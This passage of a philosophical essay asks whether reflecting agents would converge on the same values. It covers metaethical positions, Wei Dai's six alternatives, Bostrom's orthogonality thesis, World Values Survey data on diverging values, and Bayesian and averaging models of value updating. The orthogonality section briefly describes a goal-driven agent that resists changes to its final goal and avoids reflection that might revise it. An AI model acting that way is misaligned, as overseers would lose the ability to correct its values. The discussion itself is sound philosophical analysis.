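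The philosopher Richard Chappell replied, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that this changes the example. A man who doesn't suffer on Tuesdays and schedules his operations accordingly has an ordinary wish to avoid suffering. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, we have to keep the experience the same. Suppose a machine can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

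This is a good objection to the monk-like version of the case, but it still relies on our intuition that the man who chooses Tuesday has made a mistake, and Street could insist that he is merely very strange. The intuition is also a poor guide to Caligula. We suspect the man of drawing an arbitrary line through something he otherwise cares about, because the day of the week seems irrelevant to how much a pain matters. Caligula draws his line between himself and everybody else. Ordinary people also give that line a good deal of weight, so it is hard to call it arbitrary without criticising them too.

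### Moral truth and the feel of pain

If there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, different minds might converge on them, as they do on mathematical truths. This assumes that such truths exist, that careful reflection tends to discover them, and that agents that discover them come to care about them. Someone could accept the first assumption and doubt the other two. Smith agrees with McGrath that there are forms of moral realism without convergence, but he thinks that realists who believe moral facts give everyone reasons should not accept those forms.

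One version of the argument starts from what experiences feel like. A person with a severe burn seems to know directly, without inferring it, that the feeling is bad. So perhaps any mind that fully understood what burning feels like would recognise that it is bad. If the badness lies in the feeling, it doesn't matter whose feeling it is, and the mind would want less of it everywhere. This would explain how beings with nothing else in common could reach the same view. But an agent that cares only about making staples, if it felt pain, might learn only that it has reason to avoid its own. A mind that feels nothing might never have the evidence. And Caligula understands what his victims feel, and hurts them because of it.

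In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from guaranteed. They expect the true moral view to strike most people as very strange, or even alien. If moral truths don't depend on what humans want, there is little reason to expect the two to be similar. People in the future might then be more likely to share correct moral beliefs, but less likely to want what those beliefs recommend.

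Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate. Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong is already somewhat averse to stealing. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe it and be no more averse than before. Convergence in belief is more likely to produce convergence in values if internalism is true, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see problems on both accounts. If moral beliefs motivate, people who foresee this may avoid acquiring them. For example, they might avoid hearing arguments that they should give more to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate, people may accept those arguments and still not give more.

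Avoidance is a stronger objection to some forms of convergence than to others. What an agent would value after reflection can stay the same even if it refuses to hear an argument. Smith's fully rational agents can't avoid relevant truths, since they already believe all of them. If internalism and realism are both true, these idealised agents would presumably all be moved in the same direction to some degree, but actual agents might never choose to become like them.

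The essay sees some grounds for optimism that superintelligent advisers could help. Many moral disagreements may rest on different beliefs about the facts, or on errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. An adviser that reasoned better than any human could resolve many of these. But an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought, with a much better mind, may not persuade them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People may also reason without error and still disagree.

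### If there are no moral truths to find

The last possibility is central to Forethought's argument about antirealism, which focuses on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends in some way on what people prefer. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for a person if that person prefers it. Since people's preferences already differ, no future society could agree with all of them. A more refined version relies on what each person would prefer if idealised, which makes convergence at least possible.

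The subjectivist now has to say what makes the idealisation correct. If one process of reflection were objectively correct for everyone, it might lead them all to the same view. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct. Someone who has rejected an objective standard for what to value has little reason to accept one for how to decide what to value, especially if they would prefer to reflect differently. If each person instead reflects in the way they prefer, people can differ both in their starting values and in how they reflect on them.

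Two classical utilitarians could agree that the right computation is enough to produce an experience and still disagree about which experiences are best. The candidates include kinds that nobody has ever had and kinds that a person could not have without ceasing to be the same person. On an antirealist view, nothing in the experiences themselves shows both utilitarians how valuable each one is, so one may come to favour unchanging bliss and the other a sense of constant discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting shared human preferences to settle the question is like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

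People who are not utilitarians have more to settle. They need an exact theory of what makes a life go well. They must also decide whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether the value of a good diminishes as there is more of it and, if so, along what curve. Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If, for example, two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With 50 questions, the chance is about 0.5%. Real questions are not independent, since one principle may answer several at once, so agreement is more likely than in this example.

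The second set concerns reflection itself. A person has to decide whether consistency matters enough to resolve conflicts among their preferences and, if so, how. People may differ in how much weight they give to their first intuitions or to the simplicity of a theory, which arguments they find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from where they began. Removing contradictions and factual errors would not make everyone choose the same way. In Freivogel's simulations, agents agreed less often when loyalty to their starting commitments counted for more, which is a small illustration of how much such choices can matter.

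The argument is convincing against exact agreement but weaker against the claim that reflection would bring many agents to nearly the same values. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience may agree that torture is worse than either favourite, and both have moved a long way from wanting only staples. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a high standard for agreement because they think most of the possible value of the future depends on getting the details right. If they are wrong about that, approximate agreement would be worth much more than they allow, and it would take fewer coincidences to reach than exact agreement.

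In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith raises a problem that applies even to one person thinking alone. He questions the view that a person ought to value whatever some idealised version of them would value. There are many ways to idealise someone, and he doubts that any of them is privileged. One improved version of a staple-maker might spend a thousand years alone with every book on ethics, while another spends them travelling and making friends. Both would be wiser and better informed than the original. If one came to love music and the other still loved staples, it is unclear which version's values the staple-maker ought to adopt.

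The staple-maker could choose between them according to its present attitudes, but these may not favour either. It could ask which version a wiser self would trust, but then it has to choose which self counts as wiser. Carlsmith concludes that at some point an agent may have to decide what to value, because there is no ready-made answer. If an agent would endorse several ways of reflecting that lead to different values, it has no single set of reflected values for another agent's to match.

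### Wei Dai's six alternatives

There are more possibilities than realism, on which everyone could converge, and antirealism, on which nobody would. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, set out a wider range in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014). He distinguishes between facts about what to value, facts about how an agent with muddled drives and intuitions should form definite preferences, and facts about what it is rational to do given one's preferences.

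| What is the case | What it implies for convergence |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover them and act on them. | Most advanced minds come to share similar values. There may be exceptions, such as an occasional paperclip-maximiser. |
| 2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind, which has other drives as well. | Values converge in part. Most minds share some moral values and keep others of their own. |
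| 3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn drives and intuitions into preferences. | Everyone has the same correct procedure. Agents with different drives may still get different results from it. |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles on one result. | Each agent converges with itself. Agreement between agents depends on how alike they are. |
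| 5. There are no facts of either kind, and where a person's reflection leads depends on accidents such as the order of arguments. | An agent may not converge even with itself. Agents that already have definite preferences can keep them. |
| 6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational. | No correct way of reasoning could bring agents together. Any agreement would need some other cause. |

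The classification shows that an argument can succeed without settling the whole matter. Even if we were persuaded that there is a correct procedure for turning confused desires into clear ones, we would still expect the staple-makers and the paperclip-makers to disagree. A society could also reflect until its views were perfectly stable and still end up with the wrong values *for it*, because it hadn't used that procedure. If there is no correct procedure, a society can do no better than a stable result that it endorses.

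Smith's original position needs something stronger than the first alternative, since he wanted every possible ideal reasoner to agree. His newer position is closer to the second, with two shared desires and many optional ones. Street's Caligula fits the fourth. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found path dependence in their simulated agents, as one would expect on the fifth. Owen Cotton-Barratt's claim that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would agree could be true on either of the first two, depending on how close the agreement has to be. It could conceivably also be true on some of the others, if enough minds began with similar drives.

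### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Some readers will think this settles whether reason alone would lead agents to the same values. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. If the thesis is right, a machine could be far better than any human at all of these and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

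The usual argument against convergence is that an agent with a definite goal judges any proposed change to itself by whether the change would serve that goal. An agent that wants staples, for example, has a reason to adopt a different method of making decisions if it would bring more staples, but no comparable reason to stop wanting them. So an agent can become much more intelligent without acquiring better values, and it may try to avoid acquiring them.

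This is a strong objection to the view that greater skill at getting things done automatically brings moral insight. It doesn't refute moral realism, because there could be moral truths that an extremely skilled planner never notices or never cares about. Bostrom also allows that such a machine might lack some other capacity that full rationality requires. Smith could therefore accept the thesis and say that the paperclip machine is intelligent but not an ideal agent. The disagreement would then be about whether the missing capacity is part of rationality or only something that some agents happen to want.

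The thesis also concerns which minds are possible, and it leaves open how common they are. A mind that wants only paperclips may be possible even if most minds that actually arise reflect and come to agree on their values. If getting beyond a certain level of intelligence took a general talent for philosophy, and this talent also made agents uncomfortable with arbitrary goals, many agents might give up the same arbitrary goals as they became more capable. This conjecture is compatible with the possibility of a brilliant paperclip-maker, but nobody has shown that improving one's own methods takes that kind of talent. Even agents that disliked arbitrariness might disagree about which goals were arbitrary.

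The argument about protecting one's goal also assumes that the agent has a definite goal to protect. Humans mostly lack one. We have habits, drives and half-formed principles, some of which conflict, and we often can't tell what we want until we have thought about it. Such an agent has to interpret and revise its desires before it can pursue them consistently, so it can't avoid the risk of change by holding on to what it already wants. How many minds start out this way, and how similar their drives and half-formed principles are, depends on what produced them.

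## Whether common origins and common problems would lead agents to the same values

Natural selection gave humans their drives while our ancestors lived in groups whose members had to get along. If many other minds arose in a similar way, they might start with similar drives, face similar problems and reach similar values after reflecting, even if reason alone did not require it. This convergence would be a tendency with exceptions. Because the claim is about how minds actually develop, we can look for evidence, although all of it comes from one species.

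Owen Cotton-Barratt's straightforward case for convergence relies on a tendency like this, which he attributes to "something like social logic plus shared evolutionary underpinnings". His evidence is that people seem to make moral progress by reflecting and can learn from those who have thought longer. He finds the case stronger for morality than for taste in art, but weaker than for mathematics. It also seems to him stronger among people from similar cultures. His evidence about distant cultures comes mainly from past philosophers, whose societies had a good deal in common with his own. He concludes that reflection brings values together in at least some region of possible minds.

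Tom Davidson's reply that people may share too little to converge is compatible with their apparent progress. The two paperclip-makers revised their principle in different ways after meeting a coloured plastic paperclip, yet each could defend every step to its former self and would feel that it had made progress. An agent looking back will usually find its own steps persuasive, since it took them, but that isn't evidence of where another path would have led.

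Cotton-Barratt's comparison between cultures can't rule out Davidson's other explanation, conformity, because people from similar cultures share both assumptions and social pressures.

### Norms that any society would work out

In Cotton-Barratt's example, the paperclip and staple societies would probably both forbid stealing and learn to send resources where they do the most good, because a society run this way makes more of whatever it wants. He calls such norms derivable. A society's devotion to paperclips or staples is underivable, because no amount of thought about how to run a society would produce it.

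A small example shows why the product makes no difference. Suppose two workshops in the staple society each want to make as many staples as they can, and both leave their wire unguarded. In a year without theft, each makes 3 boxes. If one steals, it makes 5 boxes and its victim makes none, after which neither trusts the other and each makes 1 box a year. Let *p* be the probability, each year, that the two will still be neighbours the next. An honest workshop with an honest neighbour makes 3/(1 − *p*) boxes in total on average, while a thief makes 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty therefore does better whenever *p* is above one half, and the same calculation applies if the workshops make paperclips instead.

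Two societies could therefore have the same laws against theft without sharing any terminal values. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post compared moral convergence to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same solution, such as the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. The comparison supports agreement about means but not about terminal values, because species with similar eyes can use them for different ends.

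Common problems might lead to shared terminal values indirectly, if people come to want for its own sake something that began as a means. Cotton-Barratt thinks something like this has happened to humans, as reflection took us beyond the original purpose of making more humans. Similarly, the staple-makers' grandchildren might refuse to steal even when theft would bring more staples. If the paperclip-makers' grandchildren felt the same, the two societies would share a terminal value because their ancestors had faced the same problem.

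Even if common origins or common problems gave agents the same value, they might not keep it after reflection. An agent whose goal is to make staples might stop caring about honesty if it learned that it cares only because honesty once helped to make staples. People who learn that parental love helped to spread their ancestors' genes don't usually love their children any less, but other evolved attitudes, such as hostility to outsiders, often do lose their appeal once we understand where they came from. Any agreement that survived reflection would also cover only part of what each society wants, so two societies could both value honesty and still disagree about whether to make staples.

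### Three places where human reflection might lead

If humans are leaving behind the purpose that first shaped their morality, it is unclear where that morality will end up. Cotton-Barratt put 40% on no convergence even among humans, 15% on convergence among humans only, and 45% on something more universal. If humans don't converge, the agreement that reflection seems to bring now appears only at some levels of sophistication and later disappears. If convergence extends beyond humans, it may still include only those aliens whose moral intuitions also evolved in a social setting.

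He suspects that people who stress how complicated human values are usually have the human-only possibility in mind. He thinks human-only convergence is the least likely possibility because it requires a more complicated explanation. If reflection makes everyone's values diverge, or makes the values of a wide range of minds converge, the same pattern holds for humans and aliens. Human-only convergence requires human minds to be similar enough to each other, and different enough from all others, that reflection leads only humans to the same values. The universal possibility also allows a much shorter description of the good, such as whatever evolved social minds arrive at through moral reflection, although working out what that is might take enormous computation.

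Humans have recent common ancestors that aliens presumably don't share, and the appeal to simplicity gives this too little weight. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes the opposing case, citing the similarity of human brains and how far people have already converged on morality. The commenter expects much more agreement about whether slavery is wrong than about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thinks the most important questions are like the one about slavery. But a prohibition on slavery might be partly derivable, in which case aliens could reach it too.

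MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt human-only convergence for a different reason, which is that the preferences humans share are coarse. The strength of this argument depends on how exact the agreement has to be. If two people only need to rank most futures in roughly the same order, a common human nature might be enough, and an alien could still rank them differently. Cotton-Barratt asks only for approximate agreement, so this argument may not help him.

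Cotton-Barratt's 40% also needs some care. A commenter objected that he seemed to treat people's reflected values, in that possibility, as unrelated to their present views, culture and background. People could fail to converge and still end up closer to those who started out like them. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not explored the possibility's implications because in some sense he did not really believe in it, which seems inconsistent with giving it 40%.

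### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement is little evidence of where reflection would lead, partly because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, wants people to be healthy, and so does someone who thinks a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Neither values health for itself. Like the two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience, they would disagree more visibly if they had more power. The hedonist might create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other would consider close to worthless.

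People also have reasons to go along with the views around them, since someone with unusual moral opinions risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate. Outward conformity can then turn into sincere belief. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An observer who met only today's members might suppose that Mormons and other Americans had reasoned their way to the same view of marriage.

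Their remaining worry is that people have done too little moral reflection for us to tell whether they would end up with similar values. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be near each other, but that doesn't show they will be close after 100 miles. The essay's footnotes make this more precise by treating each person's reflection as an independent random walk on a plane. A walker's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time. The expected distance between two walkers also grows with the square root of time, but it is √2 times as large because both are moving.

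The picture of the walkers and the model give different results. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as 10 metres. If the two people are 5 metres apart after each has walked 10 metres, and both continue in straight lines, they will be about 50 miles apart after a hundred miles. If both wander at random, the expected gap grows by a factor of only about 127, to roughly 630 metres. Reflection separates them in both cases, but how far depends on whether people tend to keep going in their initial direction.

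The random walk model also bears on convergence among humans alone. The square of the typical distance between two walkers is the square of their starting distance plus the square of the distance due to wandering. Suppose two humans start 1 unit apart and an alien starts 100 units from both. If wandering alone would separate any two of them by 10 units, the humans will typically end up about 10 units apart, and the alien will still be about 100 from each. If wandering alone would separate them by 1,000 units, the humans will be about 1,000 apart and the alien about 1,005 from each (√(1,000² + 100²) ≈ 1,005), so the humans' common origin no longer makes a noticeable difference. On this model, sufficiently long reflection would end the closeness of human values, but people who endorse only a little reflection might never reach that point.

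MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to let people change more than they can now. Some people may stay as they are while others enhance their bodies, or become software and rewrite themselves. People may also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Two people who began with nearly the same outlook would then be reflecting with very different minds.

Unlike a random walker, however, a person who reflects is trying to find and correct mistakes. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a post about AI systems that learn human values imperfectly, asks whether agents with somewhat distorted values would tend to correct them. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same place, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley reaches the same river. One commenter guesses that there is a broad basin for agents that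 are careful enough. Such an agent looks for errors in its reasoning using its best current standard for what counts as an error. If that standard starts out good enough, the agent will remove mistakes faster than it introduces them, and it can also improve the standard. The commenter adds that it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about specific questions of value.

This gives a reason to doubt that reflection is only a random walk, but it doesn't establish that everyone would converge on the same values. The post lists faulty standards that people already have, such as a lack of interest in arguments against their own moral beliefs and a habit of giving status to those who sound certain. An agent with these standards may treat a good argument as a mistake. Another commenter, thinking of humans and AI systems that correct each other over many generations, would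 be astonished if only one stable outcome were possible. Each step could look reasonable to everyone who took it and still lead different groups to different outcomes. Agents that correct their errors might therefore converge in clusters, and a common starting point would matter again because it would put them in the same cluster.

### Whether moral progress is evidence of convergence

Over the last few centuries, most of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. Even most dictatorships now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better informed, more wisdom might bring more agreement.

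It is hard to judge this from our own position in history. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that modern values shaped our own, so we are bound to find that history has been moving towards views like ours. In their footnotes, they borrow an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends spread out along a beach each see the setting sun's reflection as a bright line across the water that points straight at them.

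They also offer explanations of the trend that have nothing to do with better moral thinking. Liberal values may have spread in one large wave that happened to win. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. Alternatively, liberal societies may do better economically under industrial and post-industrial conditions. Common problems would then have produced common norms, which might not outlast those problems. For example, the norms could weaken if machines did all the work and nobody's prosperity depended on free and educated workers. Or countries may have benefited from conforming as the world globalised, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

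These explanations are compatible with one another and with some real moral insight. Many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, but people in Britain had to be persuaded first, partly by argument. Still, a shared trend doesn't show that societies will end up with the same values, because a trend with several causes may stop when any one of them does.

A further difficulty is that much past progress came from people who demanded it for themselves through protest, strikes and persuasion. Similarly, honesty is worthwhile in the workshop example because a victim can stop cooperating, but that gives nobody a reason to be fair to a victim who can't respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter every day, and the prospect of digital minds designed never to complain. If agreement spreads mainly because those who are harmed can resist,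 it will tend not to protect those who can't.

People who applaud the same history may disagree about what counts as progress. A total utilitarian might regret that families became smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below 4 children per woman. Many others see smaller families as a gain in freedom. The shift to smaller families also supports Cotton-Barratt's view that humans have stopped treating the creation of more humans as their ultimate purpose.

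### What surveys of values show

It is not clear that the world's values are converging. The main evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Much of the research concerns what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values. *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy* explains that researchers measure these with 12 questions about having a say in society, control over one's own life, free personal choices and equal opportunity.

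*Cultures and Persons* describes analyses in which emancipative values, as Welzel measures them, rose in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 nations, growing wealth predicted a rise in these values, and the values also predicted growing wealth, although Welzel had to extrapolate some of the earlier scores. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the survey's sixth wave, from 2011 to 2014.

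Countries whose values move in the same direction at different speeds can still grow further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, directly measured how far apart countries were. They used 406,185 people's answers to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven survey waves, covering 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculated each country's average for each question and the standard deviation of those averages in each wave. A rising standard deviation means that countries are diverging on that question.

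Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Divergence was greatest on questions closely tied to emancipative values. Average support for these values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa. This is less movement than Welzel's work suggests, though the comparison uses different questions and averages over whole continents.

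Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the pattern with pairs of countries:

| Question | Earlier figures | Later figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | 7 → 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
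| Responsibility is an important quality in children | Canada 53%, Hong Kong 19% | Canada 47%, Hong Kong 52% | 34 → 5 points |

Canada and Hong Kong both doubled their income per person, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, and both became more accepting of homosexuality. But the gap in acceptance between them grew by half, so equal growth in wealth did not bring equal change. They moved much closer together on how much they value responsibility in children.

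The overall trend is modest. Newcomers to the survey don't explain it, because it also appeared when Jackson and Medvedev kept to countries that took part in many waves. The trend slowed over time. In 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, with no significant difference between the two later decades. Neighbouring countries, however, grew more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last, although wealth remained the strongest predictor of similarity.

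Even a large rise in variation might be temporary. Suppose ten countries all start at 0.1 on some question and all finish at 0.9, but five change a generation before the rest. The standard deviation is 0 at the start, 0.4 when the first five have changed, and 0 again at the end. A researcher who stopped halfway would report sharp divergence. The slowing pace fits a temporary rise and a lasting split equally well, but averages in Asia and Africa have stayed level, so there is no sign that the second group has started to change.

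MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Jackson and Medvedev's study but warn that they have not vetted it and that the result depends on which values one chooses and how one weights them. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that different questions might give a different answer. They conclude that globalisation and contact between groups are not enough to make values converge. If they are right, the finding weakens the optimistic reading of history, but also the idea that globalisation has been pushing the whole world to conform. Any pressure to conform would have to operate mainly among neighbours.

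The surveys record what people tell an interviewer, not the values they would hold after reflection. The answers mix terminal values with beliefs about consequences. A parent may praise obedience because they love it for its own sake, or because they live somewhere that punishes disobedient children harshly. Most respondents have presumably never examined their answers at length, and their countries have been influencing each other throughout. The growing differences in the surveys therefore don't show whether reflection makes people's values converge or diverge, and growing similarity wouldn't have shown it either.

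A more direct test would compare the same people before and after they reflect. One proposal is to hold retreats for moral reflection, record each participant's views and way of reasoning in advance, and see whether people who start in different camps end up in different camps. The organisers would have to keep participants from persuading or trying to please one another. They could not remove the influence of people the participants knew before the retreat, and they could test only humans, not aliens.

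## How observing other agents could change what an agent values

Keeping people apart during a moral retreat would make its results easier to interpret, but it would also stop them from learning what others have concluded, which people normally rely on when they work out what to value. If the staple-makers learned that another society had thought for a million years and come to love paperclips, they might take this as evidence about where their own thinking would lead, or about what is really worth wanting. They might also compromise with the other society, or drift towards its view because disagreement is uncomfortable. Any of these responses could lead them to want paperclips for their own sake, but would not always give them a reason to.

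### Other minds as evidence

Suppose the staple-makers are unsure where their reflection will end. They give a 50% chance to caring only about staples and a 50% chance to caring about staples and paperclips equally. They then observe a similar society that has finished reflecting and cares about both. If such societies end up where the staple-makers would 70% of the time, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the chance that the staple-makers would also come to care about both:

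0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

If another society reflected independently and reached the same view, the chance that this view is the staple-makers' own end point rises from 70% to about 84%, since 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84. But if that society copied its neighbour, it would have agreed whatever the staple-makers' end point was, so its agreement is no evidence and they should stay at 70%. If they think there is an even chance that it copied, they should move to about 75%.

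The staple-makers should observe different societies depending on what they want to find out. To predict their own reflected values, they should look for societies with similar starting values and similar ways of revising them. To discover a moral truth, if there is one, they should look for societies that reason well and don't all share the same blind spots. Twenty colonies founded by staple-makers could be excellent evidence of how the staple-makers' own values will change but poor evidence of moral truth, because all twenty may have inherited the same mistake.

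*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a simple rule for learning from another person's confidence. If one person gives a claim probability *p* and the other gives it *q*, both should move to *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). Two people who each start at 0.7 would both move to about 0.84. The paper offers the rule as a shortcut, since full Bayesian reasoning would require an opinion about every view the other person might have held.

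The rule works best when the two people have different evidence, and it can be hard to tell whether they do. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two experts who sort male chicks from female ones by eye. One is 70% confident that a chick is male and the other 90%, but neither can explain what they noticed. The rule raises both to about 95%, which is reasonable if they noticed different things but too high if they both responded to the same faint cue. Similarly, people often find the same act repugnant without being able to explain why, which makes it unclear whether to treat their judgments as separate pieces of evidence.

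Evidence about where reflection will lead also doesn't change where it leads. If the staple-makers' reflection would lead to staples whatever happened, observing a society of paperclip-lovers could mislead them for a while, but it couldn't make their reflected values match. Observation can cause a convergence that would not otherwise have happened only if the result of reflection can depend on what the staple-makers observe. The other society might have an argument that they would never have thought of. Or their reflection might be path-dependent, so that it could have ended in several places and what they saw determined which. In that case, it is odd to say that they learned where their reflection would lead, since there was no fact about that until they looked.

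### What an agent has to be unsure of

Under the same rule, evidence of this kind can't move an agent that is already certain. If *p* is 1, the result is 1 for any *q* above zero, so even observing a million societies that love paperclips would not change the agent's certainty.

It is less obvious what it means to be uncertain about one's own values. For the news about other societies to move an agent toward the values it would reach through reflection, the agent must already give those values some authority over what it does now. Being unsure where reflection would lead is not enough. A staple-maker that wants only staples could be unsure of this and still treat the news as a warning, because it has a reason to avoid any reflection that might change what it wants.

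An agent might change its values after observing other agents because it wants to do whatever is best and isn't sure what that is. It might want to act on whatever it would endorse after careful thought. Or it may have tastes it hasn't discovered yet, as a person can love opera without having heard any. In each case something stays fixed while the agent learns about the rest, but what it learns can change what it ultimately wants, not only its beliefs. Someone who discovers opera loves opera itself, and doesn't listen to it just to satisfy a general wish to hear whatever they love. Similarly, a belief about what it would endorse can lead an agent to want paperclips for their own sake.

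An agent that is unsure what to value may change its behaviour well before it has made up its mind. Suppose staple-makers can turn a coil of wire into either 10 boxes of staples or 15 boxes of paperclips, and are considering two views about what is valuable. The staples are worth 10 on both views, while the paperclips are worth 15 on one and nothing on the other. If the staple-makers give the view that values paperclips a 50% probability, the paperclips have an expected value of 7.5, so the staple-makers keep making staples. Observing one society raises that probability to 70% and the expected value to 10.5, so they retool the factory to make paperclips.

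Some evidence suggests that people learn about their own tastes in this way. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) studied patience in 738 people aged 14 to 24. Participants first chose repeatedly between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The researchers used these choices to estimate a number *K* for each person, assuming that a reward *R* after a delay *D* is worth *R* / (1 + *KD*) to them now. Someone with a *K* of 0.01 per day, for example, would value £100 in 100 days at £50 now. The participants then learned to predict the choices of another person, in fact a computer simulation that was moderately more or less patient than they were, and afterwards chose for themselves again.

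The model treats a person's own taste as something they have to estimate, with the other person's taste as evidence. The proportion of the gap between the two tastes that the person should close is

*u* / (*u* + 2*r* + *o*)

where *u* is their uncertainty about their own taste, *o* is their uncertainty about the other person's, and *r* measures how much tastes vary in the group to which both belong. (All three are variances, measured on the logarithm of *K*.) If all three equal 1, the person moves a quarter of the way. If *u* falls to 0.1, they move about 3% of the way, and if it is zero, they don't move at all. They also move very little if *r* is large, because the taste of someone from a very varied group tells them little about their own.

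Moutoussis and colleagues found that this model described the changes well. The assumption that people were unsure of their tastes also fitted their inconsistent choices better than the assumption that they knew their tastes and sometimes chose carelessly. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* uses the same team's model to explain how susceptibility to peers develops in adolescence, based on people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The studies share many participants, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

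The researchers paid participants according to a choice they had made for themselves and told them there were no right answers, so nobody had a financial reason to imitate the other person. Still, a person with a weak preference may be easier to influence for reasons unrelated to evidence, which would produce much the same pattern. Patience over small sums is also very different from an ultimate aim.

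### Meeting in the middle

Agents can also combine their values by averaging them. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a procedure in which each member of a group replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. The weights represent how much each member trusts the others. The group repeats this with the new opinions until they settle. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended a similar procedure as a rational way for people who respect one another to reach a consensus.

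Both dealt with opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to values. Suppose the paperclip-makers give paperclips a weight of 0.9 and staples 0.1, while the staple-makers give paperclips 0.1. The paperclip-makers place a trust of 0.2 in the staple-makers and 0.8 in themselves, and the staple-makers place 0.4 in the paperclip-makers and 0.6 in themselves.

| Round | Paperclip-makers' weight on paperclips | Staple-makers' weight on paperclips |
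|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eventually | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The gap shrinks by 60% in each round. The final value is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.63, which is closer to the paperclip-makers' original view because the staple-makers trusted the paperclip-makers more than the reverse. The final value depends only on the ratio of the two trust levels. If both were a tenth as large, the societies would still settle at 0.63, but much more slowly. On this model, even very slight mutual trust produces complete agreement if the process is repeated often enough, which is a reason to be suspicious of the model.

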